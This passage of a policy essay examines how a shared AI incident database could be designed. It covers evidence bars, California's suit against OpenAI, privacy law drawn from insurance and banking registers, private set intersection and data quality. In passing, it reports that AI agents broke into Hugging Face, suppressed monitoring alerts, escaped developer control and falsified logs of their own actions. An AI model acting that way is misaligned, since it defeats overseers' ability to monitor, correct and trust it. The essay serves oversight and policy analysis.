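An evidence bar could help if it covered the analysis a developer writes for the shared database but not the underlying facts. The US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 takes this approach with hospitals. It protects the safety analyses they prepare for specialist safety organisations but not original medical records, so a patient who sues can still get the chart. Likewise, a company attacked by an AI agent should still be able to get the agent's logs and the developer's internal messages and monitoring alerts. The company would have to do its own analysis, which is a real burden, but it would lose no evidence that would have existed without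 the database.

Relief from liability is harder to justify. Aviation offers a limited form of it. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for a pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and promptly reports it to NASA's system, though not for crimes or accidents. Injured people can still sue. If a developer could cancel its liability for a break-in by reporting it, it would have less reason to prevent the next one, and companies like Hugging Face would pay for the damage. At most, it seems reasonable for regulators to reduce a penalty after a prompt and complete report. The US task force has discussed letting banks, energy companies and emergency services report attacks without fear of legal consequences, but it had adopted no new protection by mid-November, according to EconoTimes.

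### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of testing models without proper oversight despite knowing they were dangerous, and of misleading the public about its safeguards. He is suing under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. He wants restitution, the surrender of profits from the alleged violations, court orders to change OpenAI's practices, and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

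OpenAI's spokesman said the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He also pointed to the detailed technical and independent reports published since the attack (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

Some of the evidence in the case came from OpenAI, but that does not show that disclosure caused the suit. Bonta cites the company's own disclosure that internal agents had managed to suppress monitoring alerts, and its admission to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. However, Hugging Face had announced the break-in before OpenAI did, so the state had a reason to investigate regardless of what OpenAI published. Bonta's office also served a subpoena on 30 September.

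Much of the complaint is about how little OpenAI disclosed. The company had made only 27 of the incidents public, and Bonta says it answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI has yet to answer these allegations in court. If they are accurate, greater openness with investigators might have weakened part of the case against it.

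The size of the penalties depends heavily on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted each of 80 incidents once against each of the two named defendants, they would owe a total of $400,000, or $5,000 per incident. If it instead counted each customer who received a misleading promise about safety, a million customers would bring the total to $5 billion.

Even the lower figure could discourage developers from contributing. In the illustrative calculation with six equal developers, contributing was worth $3,000 per record. A $5,000 penalty would cancel this out if filing the record raised the chance of paying it by 60 percentage points. Such an increase seems unlikely for a break-in that the victim has already noticed, but quite possible for an incident that nobody outside the company knows about. Developers therefore have the strongest reason to stay silent about the failures that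 others are least able to discover.

A bar on using reports as evidence, copied from the insurance model, would probably not have stopped California, because the insurance model lets the public authority use what it receives. The bar would matter more if Hugging Face or one of its customers sued.

### Keeping victims and regulators informed

The main objection to a confidential database is that developers could tell one another about failures without anyone else finding out. OpenAI took a month to tell Australia about the breach of its Medicare portal, and a company that had already reported such a breach to its peers might feel even less urgency. Ben Colman, who runs a company that detects deepfakes, told Bloomberg Government that when organisations don't have to announce a data breach, customers may learn of it only once their information is for sale on the dark web, and that until then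 only the attackers know.

When reports of harm circulate only among developers, regulators also lose a way to find gaps in their powers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) argues that reports of harm after a model's release can show authorities which problems they can handle with their existing powers and where they need new ones. Sean McGregor, who launched the AI Incident Database, told Bloomberg Government that without good public statistics, people will blame even the most responsible company for harm done by the least responsible one.

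Mandatory reports and notices to victims should stay separate from the shared database. A developer should have to notify the people affected, and file any report the law requires, whether or not it contributes a record. Contributing should never count as giving notice or extend a legal deadline. The evidence bar should not cover these notices, because a victim who learns of a break-in from a developer's letter must be able to show the letter to a court. The operator could also publish yearly totals by type of failure, which would give the public some of the statistics McGregor wants without exposing the analysis in individual reports.

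The Frontier Model Forum reasonably worries that companies will share less if sharing can trigger reporting duties. The law can address this by basing the duty on the event and the date the developer learned of it. A developer with a reportable break-in would then have the same duty whether or not it told the database.

A developer could still first learn of its own failure from the database, perhaps because another company's misuse report matches its agents' activity. The legal deadline would run from the match, so a cautious lawyer might advise the developer not to search. The operator can remove that option by sending every member its matches automatically, as ClaimSearch does when an adjuster enters a claim.

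## Privacy law and the people named in the records

Automatic matching makes it harder for a company to miss a warning, but it also sends people's details to companies they may never have dealt with. Some of those people will have done nothing wrong. Irish insurers had pooled their claims for more than two decades before a privacy regulator looked closely at who was searching the records and why.

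### The investigation of Insurance Link

Ireland's privacy regulator, the Data Protection Commissioner, published the results in March 2011 as an appendix to its 2010 annual report. Insurance Link, the Irish claims database, then held 2,441,838 claims, covering a large part of the population. Its members were insurers and organisations that pay their own claims, such as city councils and a department store.

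The investigators first obtained the records of uploads and searches for March 2010 from the company that hosted the database. That month, 658 people used the system 27,583 times. The investigators then asked 26 member organisations which claim each search related to. Insurance Link had no field where a searcher could enter a claim number, so members had to reconstruct the answers from their own files. The regulator had to ask 19 of them for further information.

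It confirmed improper searches at more than half of the members. An employee at Zurich had looked up a celebrity who had no claims. Staff at Aviva and FBD had searched on the same day for someone whose court case was in the newspapers. Others had looked up relatives, cars they were thinking of buying and a house for sale.

Many people with access did not seem to need it. Of 1,725 authorised users, 62 per cent made no search that month, and at Quinn Insurance 138 of the 599 authorised users had left the company. Insurance Link included a tool for monitoring staff searches, but members made no meaningful use of it and some did not know it existed. The older paper system protected privacy better by accident, because every request took time and left a record.

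A shared AI database could prevent much of this by blocking any search that does not cite an open case. The operator could compare a sample of searches with the cases they cite, and withdraw access from anyone who has not searched for three months.

The regulator also objected to insurers uploading "pre-claims", which are reports of events that had not led to a claim. A shopper who slipped in a supermarket and filled in an accident form could end up in the database without knowing it. So could a policyholder who only asked how a claim would affect a no-claims bonus. One insurer had uploaded some 30,000 of these records. They looked like real claims, so a person who later claimed honestly might seem to have hidden an earlier one.

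The Irish Times' *Insurers to discuss code after report identifies breaches of data law* describes a man who asked FBD, on his partner's behalf, how claiming for a replacement car key would affect her policy. He received a refusal notice with a claim number, and said his partner was now party to a declined claim that nobody had made.

British insurers deliberately keep records of incidents without claims in CUE, but the Irish regulator would generally accept such records only if they were anonymous. AI developers can meet that standard for most near misses, because a record of an agent trying to get around a control does not need a customer's name. But if a developer suspects a user of phishing and then clears them, the report has to be removed from the shared database, or another developer may treat the suspicion as a finding.

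A few insurers had searched Insurance Link before quoting a price. This broke the purpose limitation rule, which bars a company from using data for a purpose incompatible with the one it was collected for. The regulator doubted that asking applicants for consent at that stage would solve the problem, because someone who needs cover has little real choice. After a match, insurers also sent one another whole files, often including medical reports, at a claims handler's request. The regulator said that to do this they needed a court order or the person's explicit consent, and that only law enforcement could rely on the legal exception for investigating crime.

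It framed its demands as recommendations, though it wanted several carried out immediately. Members had to:

- stop uploading pre-claims and delete the existing ones;
- stop searching the database to price quotes;
- name Insurance Link on their forms, where many had mentioned only an unnamed industry database;
- check staff searches at random;
- delete the amounts paid on claims, and nearly all records more than ten years old.

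According to The Irish Times' *'Unprecedented' number of data protection breaches by insurers*, insurers agreed to remove the data after the regulator threatened legal action. The ban on underwriting searches seems to have been temporary, since Irish insurers now use the database to validate underwriting data.

The investigation did not settle whether pooling more than two million claims was proportionate, which the regulator questioned because few people commit fraud. The insurers' federation replied that the database protects honest policyholders, who pay for fraud through their premiums. The regulator let the database continue but said the industry would have to keep justifying it. AI developers would find it much harder to justify pooling records on all their users than records on only the accounts they had closed for harmful use.

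### The European tests for data about suspects

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the European Union since 2018, sets a similar test. A company that shares data about suspected fraudsters usually relies on its "legitimate interest", one of the six legal grounds for using personal data. The company must show that the interest is real and lawful, that it needs the data to pursue that interest, and that the person's own interests and rights do not outweigh it.

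The GDPR's preamble names fraud prevention as a legitimate interest. Whether a company passes the necessity and balancing tests depends on what it shares. A developer would probably pass them if it shared an email address used for phishing, but probably not if it shared the user's entire chat history, including questions about an illness. Health information has extra protection in any case.

Companies need more than a legitimate interest to use data about criminal convictions and offences. Article 10 of the GDPR allows this use only under the control of an official authority, or where EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards. A misuse report that accuses a named person of phishing or writing malware would probably fall under this article, while a report that somebody broke a developer's rules on spam might not.

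In the Netherlands, the privacy regulator can license companies to share data about offences, and has done so for banks and insurers. According to a government answer to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the regulator approved their rules from 1 April 2021. It was satisfied that the companies had a weighty interest in using the data and would probably handle it with care. The scheme covers only licensed financial companies working in the Netherlands. AI developers who wanted to share the same kind of record across Europe would probably need authorisation from each country, or a new EU law.

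### The Dutch register that answers only hit or no hit

*Protocol Incidentenwaarschuwingssysteem Financiële Instellingen* (Verbond van Verzekeraars, 2026), written jointly by five industry bodies, sets out the rules of the Dutch scheme. Each member keeps its own incident register, which records what happened, who was involved and what the company did about it. Only the member's security department can consult the incident register directly. An attached reference register contains little more than names, addresses and dates of birth, or company registration numbers. Staff at other members can search the reference register, but they see only "hit" or "no hit".

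A hit starts a fixed procedure:

1. The employee who searched checks that the details really match the applicant, and informs the security department of their own company.
2. That department asks the security department that made the entry to explain it.
3. The first department considers the explanation and advises the employee, for example to accept the applicant on certain conditions.
4. Only after receiving this advice may the company take the listing into account.

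The search system automatically notifies both security departments of a hit, so either can check whether anyone asked for the explanation. It also logs who searched, from where, when and with what result. If a search finds no match and a member lists the person within the next two months, the system can still report a late hit.

A member must list anyone whose conduct threatens financial institutions, their customers or their staff, if the member has sufficiently established the person's involvement and the listing is proportionate. If in doubt, the member must leave the person out. *Uitspraak 2024 0972* (2024), a decision by Kifid, the Dutch complaints body for financial services, cites a Supreme Court ruling that listing someone for a suspected crime requires stronger grounds than a reasonable suspicion. In principle, the member also reports the crime to the police.

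Entries last at most eight years unless something new happens. Eight years is the normal period under the protocol, but members should consider a shorter one, for instance if the person was very young or acted under threat. If an investigation does not establish that the person was involved, the member must delete the person's data from the incident register too.

A letter quoted in Kifid's *Uitspraak 2021 0636* (2021) shows how serious a listing can be. ABN AMRO told a customer that €20,000 paid into an account had come from fraud. The bank blocked the customer's accounts, said it would close them in four weeks, and recorded the customer in its incident register for eight years. It also added the customer's name and date of birth to the reference register, so the customer could expect questions at other banks.

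Members must tell a person about an entry no later than when they first share it, but may delay if doing so would damage an investigation. Anyone listed can ask to see the data and have errors corrected, and can object to the listing. The member normally has a month to reply. If that does not settle the matter, the person can go to a court, the privacy regulator or Kifid. Some customers succeed. In *Uitspraak Geschillencommissie Financiële Dienstverlening nr. 2021-0213* (2021), Kifid's disputes committee granted at least part of a customer's claim against Rabobank in a case under an earlier version of the protocol.

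Under the Dutch rule, a member that wrongly lists someone, or that uses a listing wrongly or disproportionately, is liable for the resulting damage unless it was not at fault. American good-faith immunity gives reporting companies more protection. The Dutch rule gives companies a stronger reason to check before they list someone, though it might also discourage them from contributing.

These are only rules for what members should do, and Irish insurers had rules too. Dutch members must check their own compliance every two years and write a report, but the industry bodies can demand a copy only when a member breaks the protocol or they suspect it has. The operator of an AI incident database would do better to receive every report routinely.

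### American law follows the purpose of the record

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR. The most relevant federal law is the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which regulates "consumer reports". These are reports about a person's credit, character, reputation or way of life that companies use to decide whether to offer credit, insurance, a job or certain other things. An organisation that regularly assembles information to supply such reports is a consumer reporting agency.

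The Fair Credit Reporting Act covers some records of insurance claims but not others, depending on their purpose. According to a 2011 staff report by the FTC, the federal consumer protection agency, an investigator's report is not a consumer report if it is supplied solely to help an insurer decide whether a claim is valid. But a company that compiles people's claims histories so that insurers can decide whether to cover them is a consumer reporting agency. The same claim can therefore appear in a claims database outside the Act and in an underwriting register that the Act covers.

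A report built from data collected for credit decisions can fall under the Fair Credit Reporting Act even when a company uses it for another purpose. In the Eleventh Circuit case *Yang v. Government Employees Insurance Company* (1998), an adjuster at the insurer GEICO suspected that James Yang's claim after a car accident was fraudulent. GEICO's investigators obtained a report on him from the credit bureau Equifax. It listed his addresses, his employers and five organisations that had asked about his credit, four of them debt collectors. GEICO used the report only to assess the claim, but the appeals court held that it was a consumer report because Equifax had collected the data for credit decisions.

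The same court had earlier reached the opposite result in the case of Roger Hovater, after an arsonist burned down his family's home. An investigator had reported that Hovater had large gambling debts and knew arsonists. That report was far more damaging than Yang's, but the Act did not cover it because the investigator had compiled it only for the insurance claim. People can therefore have fewer rights over a serious accusation than over a milder one.

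When the Act applies, the agency must follow reasonable procedures to keep its reports accurate, show people their files on request and investigate entries they dispute. A company that turns someone down because of a report, even in part, must tell them. The FTC's staff say that an unpaid, non-profit exchange can be a consumer reporting agency, and that the Act may cover a report that names no one if somebody could reasonably link it to a person. In 2025, the federal consumer finance regulator dropped a proposal to treat data brokers that sell sensitive information as consumer reporting agencies, according to Goodwin's *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026).

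It is less clear whether the Act would cover a shared database of people who misused AI. Refusing someone a chatbot subscription is not a decision about credit, insurance or a job, but the Act also covers some other transactions that consumers start for personal purposes. The FTC's staff give renting a flat and paying by cheque as examples. They also treat a record of bounced cheques as a consumer report if a bank uses it to close a personal account. A database that led AI developers to close personal accounts looks rather similar. The Act does not cover records about companies, so business accounts are less of a problem.

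According to FTC staff, the supplier of a report can stay outside the Act by making recipients certify that they will not use the report to decide who is eligible for a service, auditing them, and acting against those who break the promise. The operator of an AI incident database could do this if members used the records only to look for attacks in their own logs. If members want to use the records to refuse customers, the operator should plan to meet the Act's duties on accuracy, access and disputes. Europeans in the database would have similar rights anyway.

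### What a misuse report needs to contain

Failure reports raise fewer privacy problems than misuse reports because they are mainly about a company's system. They can still contain personal data, such as the Hugging Face users' credentials that OpenAI's agents found, but other developers can learn from the failure without that data. Misuse reports are meant partly to help others recognise a particular person or group, so removing every identifier would defeat that purpose.

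The Dutch division between a short index and a detailed file would suit misuse reports well:

| Information | Where to keep it |
|---|---|
| Email addresses, telephone numbers, payment identifiers and web domains used in the attack | An index that other developers can search |
| Dates, the model, the type of misuse and the grounds for suspicion | A case file that the reporting developer's security team explains after a match |
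| The few prompts that show the method | The case file, with the names of victims and bystanders removed |
| The rest of the conversation and any uploaded files | The reporting developer's own systems, unless a court or another legal duty requires disclosure |

Conversations need particular care because the person behind a phishing campaign may also have asked the chatbot about a divorce or a medical test, and may have uploaded files containing stolen data about hundreds of victims. Sending the whole conversation to five other developers would expose those victims again. It would also repeat the Irish insurers' habit of exchanging complete files after a match.

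The identifiers also differ in how long they remain useful. An IP address may belong to a whole office or pass to a stranger within days, so it should only support a match based on other evidence, and the operator should delete it within weeks. Telephone companies reassign old numbers to new customers. The Dutch limit of eight years would therefore be much too long for most of the index, even if a developer had good reason to keep a serious offender's record for that time. A sensible default might be one year, which the reporting developer could extend if it saw new activity.

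### Banning a user on another developer's word

The Dutch protocol does not allow a bank to refuse a customer solely because of a hit in the shared records. The reasons apply at least as strongly to AI developers, even though a company can usually choose its customers and a developer might think it safest to ban anyone another developer has reported. The account holder's API key may have been stolen, or the other developer may have mistaken a security researcher's tests for an attack. Even a correct report might concern something that the developer checking the records permits.

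After a match, the second developer should ask for the grounds for the record and examine its own logs. If it finds similar misuse, it can close the account on its own evidence. If it finds nothing, it could monitor the account more closely or block only the riskiest functions, such as tools for attacking computer networks. In an emergency it might have to suspend the account first and investigate later, which seems reasonable if the suspension ends automatically after a few days unless an employee confirms it.

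Bans based on other companies' reports would also make the database less reliable. Suppose one developer mistakenly reports a user, and a second closes the user's account because of that report. If closing an account triggers a new report, the second developer files one. A third developer then sees two reports and takes them as independent confirmation, although only one company saw anything suspicious. The Dutch protocol identifies the member that first listed a person as the "primary source". An AI database should go further and accept misuse reports only from developers that observed the misuse themselves.

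People also need to know when a shared record has affected them. In American law, *15 USC 1681a* defines "adverse action" to include certain decisions on transactions that a consumer started, as well as refusals of credit or insurance. Even where no law requires it, a developer could tell a banned user that a shared record played a part, who holds it and how to challenge it. This could warn real attackers, but the Dutch approach allows a delay during an investigation if the security department writes down its reasons.

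Losing access everywhere is a heavier penalty than losing one account. Dutch banks and health insurers limit this harm by making sure people on the register can still get a basic bank account and basic health cover under certain conditions. AI models are not yet as necessary as a bank account, but some people already depend on them for work. Since only a few companies offer the most capable models, a shared list could exclude someone from nearly all of them at once. Developers could still offer listed people a restricted service, at least while an appeal is pending.

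### Why hashing does not hide a telephone number

Developers might try to avoid the privacy problem by sharing hashes instead of identifiers. A hash function turns any text into a fixed-length string of characters. The same telephone number always gives the same string, so two companies can find matches by comparing strings. Nobody can run the function backwards to recover the number.

An attacker can recover hashed telephone numbers without reversing the hash function. A ten-digit number has ten billion possible values, so a computer that tries a billion guesses a second can hash them all in ten seconds, then look up which guess produced each string. Email addresses are more varied, but an attacker can start with the billions that have leaked in past data breaches.

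Adding a secret text to every telephone number before hashing it keeps outsiders from recovering the numbers by guessing. But all members need the same secret for their hashes to match, so any member can recover the others' numbers. A deliberately slow hash function helps somewhat. If each guess took a tenth of a second, one processor would need about 32 years to try every number, but 10,000 processors would need about 28 hours. Hashed telephone numbers therefore remain personal data under the GDPR, and the rules on notice, access and deletion still apply to them.

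### Comparing lists without revealing them

A method called private set intersection gives much better protection. It lets two companies find the entries that their lists have in common without showing each other the rest. Suppose developer A is investigating some accounts and wants to know whether any of them appear on developer B's list:

1. Both developers turn each identifier into a large number, using the same public method.
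2. A scrambles its numbers with a secret key and sends them to B, which cannot unscramble them or test guesses without A's key.
3. B scrambles them a second time with its own secret key and returns them in the same order.
4. B also scrambles its own list with its key, shuffles it and sends it to A.
5. A scrambles B's list with A's key and compares the two sets of results. The order of scrambling makes no difference, so the same identifier gives the same result in both.

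A small example shows that the order doesn't matter. Each party scrambles a number by raising it to the power of its key, dividing by 23 and keeping the remainder. In this example, a telephone number has been converted to 5, A's key is 3 and B's key is 7. If A goes first, 5 becomes 10, and B then turns 10 into 14. If B goes first, 5 becomes 17, and A then turns 17 into 14. Real systems use far larger numbers so that nobody can work out the keys.

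At the end, A knows which of its own identifiers are on B's list and how long that list is. B knows only how many identifiers A checked. A can then ask B's security team about the matches, as a Dutch bank would after a hit. Six developers who compared lists in pairs would need 15 exchanges for each round, which a computer can easily handle. The method finds only exact matches, so both developers would need to use a common format. Otherwise, a telephone number written with a country code on one list would not match the same number written without it on the other.

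Matching scrambled identifiers also doesn't show whether A has a legitimate reason for each query. If A submitted all ten billion possible telephone numbers, the matches would reveal every number on B's list. B therefore has to limit how many identifiers A may check. Because B sees only scrambled numbers, it can't confirm that each one belongs to a real case. An independent auditor would have to visit A and compare its queries with its open investigations, much as the Irish regulator compared searches with claims.

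## Data quality: common formats, matching and false matches

The common format that developers need for comparing scrambled lists is a matter of consistency, one of four qualities that determine how far a company can rely on someone else's record:

- Completeness means that the record contains the details another company needs. A misuse report without an email address, a telephone number or a technique gives other developers nothing to look for.
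- Consistency means that contributors describe the same thing in the same format and the same words.
- Timeliness means that the record arrives while it is still useful and changes when the facts do.
- Accuracy means that the record is true.

A prompt, complete and neatly formatted record can still name the wrong person.

### One format for every kind of claim

ClaimSearch inherited separate files for different kinds of insurance. In 2000, ISO was asking contributors to adopt the Universal Format, a single layout for all types of claims. According to Insurance Journal, more than 4,000 insurers, self-insured organisations and claims administrators were reporting to the database at the time, and the new layout made it easier for them to update their claims every month.

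Insurers took more than a decade to adopt the Universal Format. They sent over 85 per cent of claims in it by November 2010 (Verisk, 2010) and over 96 per cent by June 2012 (Verisk, 2012). The format has room for more details, and it lets a search on one kind of claim find matches in another, so an adjuster handling a car crash can also see an earlier injury claim. Insurers had good reason to switch, but each probably had to change its own software first. AI developers have few pooled records to convert, so agreeing on a format now would save them a lot of work.

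A common format does not help if contributors leave its fields blank. In an article for insurers, a former fraud investigator who now works for Verisk recalls that their employer sent ClaimSearch only the fields switched on in its claims software, though the investigator had assumed the database held all the relevant data. Some insurers set up their connections to the database decades ago. When new fields appeared, the investigator's company didn't always add them to its connection, so some useful details never reached ClaimSearch.

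Blank fields prevent more matches than one might expect, because a field can produce a match only if both records contain it. Suppose insurers fill in the telephone number on 60 per cent of claims, and one insurer's gaps are unrelated to another's. Two claims by the same person will then both include a number only 36 per cent of the time. If insurers filled in the number on 90 per cent of claims, both would include it 81 per cent of the time.

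The first report of a claim often contains little information. Verisk asks insurers to replace the record as they learn more, and again when they close the claim. AI developers should do the same. A developer might first know only an attacker's email address and discover a payment card a week later. It should add the card to the existing record, because a new record would look like a second case.

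The former investigator also advises insurers to make their software enforce required fields, to test the connection after every system change and to audit what they send. The operator of an AI incident database could run some of these checks itself. Every few months it could ask each member to submit an invented case with every field filled in, and see which fields arrive. This would catch faulty connections. To catch careless or worthless filings, the operator could compare real records with the member's evidence.

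### An error at the Irish Credit Bureau

An operator can also damage records that its members supplied correctly. The Irish Credit Bureau ran a loan database that received some 3.5 million updates a month from about 280 lenders. Once a borrower had repaid a loan, a filter blocked further changes to the loan's record. *In the matter of Irish Credit Bureau DAC* (2021), a decision by Ireland's Data Protection Commission, explains how the bureau accidentally removed this filter.

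On 28 June 2018, the bureau changed its code so that certain accounts could accept later payments. The change was meant to make the database more accurate, but it also switched off the filter. Over the next nine weeks, routine updates from lenders overwrote the records of 15,120 closed accounts, leaving most of them with a closing date that was too recent. The bureau's staff had not tested whether the filter still worked. The filter was 20 years old, and they did not know what kind of updates some lenders' systems were sending.

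A lender noticed the problem on 27 August, when a customer's closing date and credit score changed for no good reason. The bureau kept a log of every change to the database, so it found the cause within two days and restored the data by 31 August. By then it had disclosed 1,062 wrong records. It sent new reports to the borrowers who had directly received wrong ones. It also contacted 130 lenders that had read affected records but had not supplied any of the wrong updates. It sent them both the wrong and the restored data and asked them to review their lending decisions.

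No lender told the bureau that it had refused anyone credit because of the error, though one had questioned a borrower's mortgage application. It is often hard to know how much such mistakes harm people. After Bank of Ireland UK sent credit reference agencies wrong data about its customers, the British regulator concluded that nobody could determine the actual damage to each customer, according to The Irish Times' *Bank of Ireland UK reprimanded for credit profile mistakes impacting 3000 customers* (2023).

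The Irish Credit Bureau argued that it took data directly from its members and had little opportunity to judge whether the data were accurate. The Data Protection Commission took this into account but still held the bureau responsible for protecting the accuracy of its database. The bureau alone had decided how the database worked, so its members did not share legal responsibility for running it. The bureau received a reprimand and a €90,000 fine, according to the commission's case summary, *Inquiry into the Irish Credit Bureau DAC*.

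Contributors remain responsible for the data they send. In 2022 Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined Bank of Ireland a total of €463,000 over corrupted data it had sent to a different register, which the central bank runs and lenders must use, according to McCann FitzGerald's *The Data Protection Commission Concludes Inquiry into Bank of Ireland Data Breaches*. An AI database should likewise make the operator responsible for the software and each developer responsible for the records it submits.

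The bureau's repair is a good model for corrections, although the bureau took three weeks after restoring the data to reach all 130 lenders. The operator of an AI database should log who receives each record so that it can automatically send them any correction. It should include the old and new versions and ask whether the recipient acted on the old one. A developer that closed an account partly because of a mistaken record could then reopen it. People can't use any legal right they have to dispute an entry if they don't know the entry exists.

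The operator could also have caught the error sooner with an automatic alarm, instead of relying on a lender to notice one odd date. These records should almost never change, so a computer could easily have detected thousands of changes to them.

### How software finds a match

Matching software usually starts by putting details into a standard form, for example by adding country codes to telephone numbers. It then compares the new record with the stored ones, and may allow for small differences such as a misspelt surname. Agreement on a detail counts for more if strangers rarely share it, so a matching telephone number counts for more than a matching surname. ISO's sample report scored the driver's earlier claims on this principle.

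The software reports every pair of records that scores above a threshold. Lowering the threshold finds more of the real connections but also links more unrelated people.

Even a correct match usually has an innocent explanation. According to Verisk, 76 per cent of ClaimSearch searches in 2012 found matches, with an average of five matching claims each. Insurers refer only a tiny share of claims to NICB as questionable, because most people with several claims have had several accidents.

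### Ten thousand false matches

False matches are a separate problem, and they become serious when a company checks many accounts to find a few attackers. Suppose a developer checks 10 million accounts against the shared database, and 1,000 of them belong to known bad actors. The check catches 90 per cent of the bad actors' accounts and wrongly matches 0.1 per cent of the others.

This check finds 900 of the 1,000 accounts, but it also wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the remaining 9,999,000, or about 10,000. The developer therefore has roughly 10,900 matches, of which only about 8 per cent are right.

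The developer then applies a second check, based on different evidence. It keeps 80 per cent of the true matches and 1 per cent of the false ones.

| | Bad actors' accounts | Other people's accounts | Share of matches that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first check | 900 | About 10,000 | 8 per cent |
| After the second check | 720 | About 100 | 88 per cent |

The second check makes the list much more useful, but it also removes 180 real bad actors. If an employee needed 15 minutes to review each match, the first list would take about 2,700 hours, or roughly a year and a half, and the second about 200 hours, or five weeks.

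These results depend on the two checks making different mistakes. For example, a first check that compares telephone numbers could wrongly match a stranger who now has a number that an attacker gave up. A second check on payment cards would probably clear the stranger, but a check on a messaging account registered to the same number might repeat the error. If the second check kept 20 per cent of the false matches instead of 1 per cent, about 2,000 would remain, and only 26 per cent of the remaining matches would be correct.

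Even the better list includes about 100 people who have done nothing wrong. A developer that automatically closed every account on the list would ban them too, so a match is only a reason to investigate.

### AI databases that do not fit together

Developers can match misuse reports by email address or telephone number, but failure reports have no such identifiers. To find out whether another company has seen the same failure, a developer has to search descriptions of what happened, which works only if both companies use similar terms. The public AI databases show how difficult this is.

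The AIAAIC Repository is an independent collection of incidents and controversies involving AI and algorithms. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) compared its fields with those of the AI Incident Database (AIID) and found that only six were compatible. The AIID had no fields for the countries or sectors affected, while AIAAIC did not record who was harmed in the way the AIID did. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) adds that the AIID had no field for the name of the application. Someone looking for every incident involving one product could filter the AIAAIC list but would have to search the descriptions in the AIID.

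The databases also differ in how they define an incident. AIAAIC's definition, which Sidhu and colleagues quote, includes potential harm but requires that the event "becomes public". A failure that a developer reported only in confidence would therefore not count.

Combining the databases creates duplicates. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, studied 9,705 entries from the AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor. They did not remove duplicates across the three, so the number of incidents could be well below 9,705. A shared database would face the same problem whenever a developer and a victim both reported the same incident, which is another reason for linking reports under a common incident number.

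Because public databases lack technical detail, researchers can use them to identify broad trends but not causes, according to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025).

Developers hold much more of the missing information, but not all of it. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, warn that some facts are permanently lost, even where the law requires a report. A customer may have changed the system, the logs may not cover the right period, or somebody may have destroyed them. METR found that OpenAI's agents had falsified some records of their own actions, so surviving logs may also be inaccurate.

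### A short form with many recipients

People who discover a flaw in an AI system face a confusing choice of forms. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, surveyed 12 reporting schemes run by developers, cybersecurity organisations and incident databases. They found five problems:

- Many researchers did not know that the reporting channels existed, or which one applied to their case.
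- It was often unclear what a scheme accepted, and the schemes sorted flaws and harms into incompatible categories.
- Forms asked for very different amounts of information, from 7 fields to 53, and often left out details that the recipient needed. Most asked only for the name of the model, but developers also need to know its version, how the person reached it and where they were.
- Recipients rarely passed reports on. The survey found little evidence that developers shared them with competitors whose models might have the same weakness, so the person who found a flaw had to fill in several forms.
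- Few schemes gave guidance on evidence that is illegal to possess, such as child sexual abuse material.

The researchers then built a form, FLARE-AI, after consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations. It opens with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The answers determine which questions follow. Only six fields are required, although a full report can have up to 30. The person reporting can download the result or send it to many developers, security agencies and databases at once, in a format their software can read. The system does not handle reports involving child sexual abuse material and instead directs people to the appropriate authorities.

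The researchers have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs. FLARE-AI is meant for people who find flaws in someone else's system, and they may give up if a form is too long. Developers filing their own reports have more time and better information, but every extra required field still makes contributing more work.

A shared database could also work with six required fields. For a misuse report, the minimum standard for earning access already includes five: the dates, the model, an identifier or technique, the grounds for suspicion and whether the model complied. The sixth could be the type of event, chosen from a short list. The model field should also ask for the version and how the user accessed it. A failure report could replace the identifier and the grounds for suspicion with the control that failed and how the developer found out. Every field should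 accept "unknown". Security researchers who tested early versions of FLARE-AI complained when that option was missing. Without it, some people will guess, and readers won't be able to tell the guesses from facts.

### Two people, one incident

A short list of event types is useful only if different people choose the same entry for the same incident. Researchers often measure this with Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for agreement by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two people give the same label to 80 of 100 incidents and would have agreed on 60 by chance. They agreed on 20 more than chance would predict, out of a possible 40, so kappa is 0.5. Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure.

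Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, collected 1,331 public reports of AI incidents involving children. Two people independently labelled a random sample of 150. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.73 on the type of harm and 0.67 on how the system had failed. By convention, alphas between 0.67 and 0.80 support only tentative conclusions. Their agreement on whether to flag an incident for a plausible worst case, measured by kappa, was 0.58. They had particular trouble separating improper use from malicious use. Developers will have similar difficulty with misuse reports, because the same prompt can come from a careless user or an attacker.

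Agreement can be much higher in a narrower setting. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), engineers sorted production failures into four types of cause. They tested written rules on some of the failures, discussed their disagreements and revised the rules. When they later labelled 31 failures a second time, kappa was 0.89. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) reports perfect agreement on 20 incidents in six categories, but one of the two labellers had designed the study and the other had written a work it cites.

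The samples are small and the studies differ in many ways, so nobody can say exactly what made the engineers more consistent. The four categories and tested rulebook probably helped. Developers can copy both, and can classify their own failures from logs instead of news reports.

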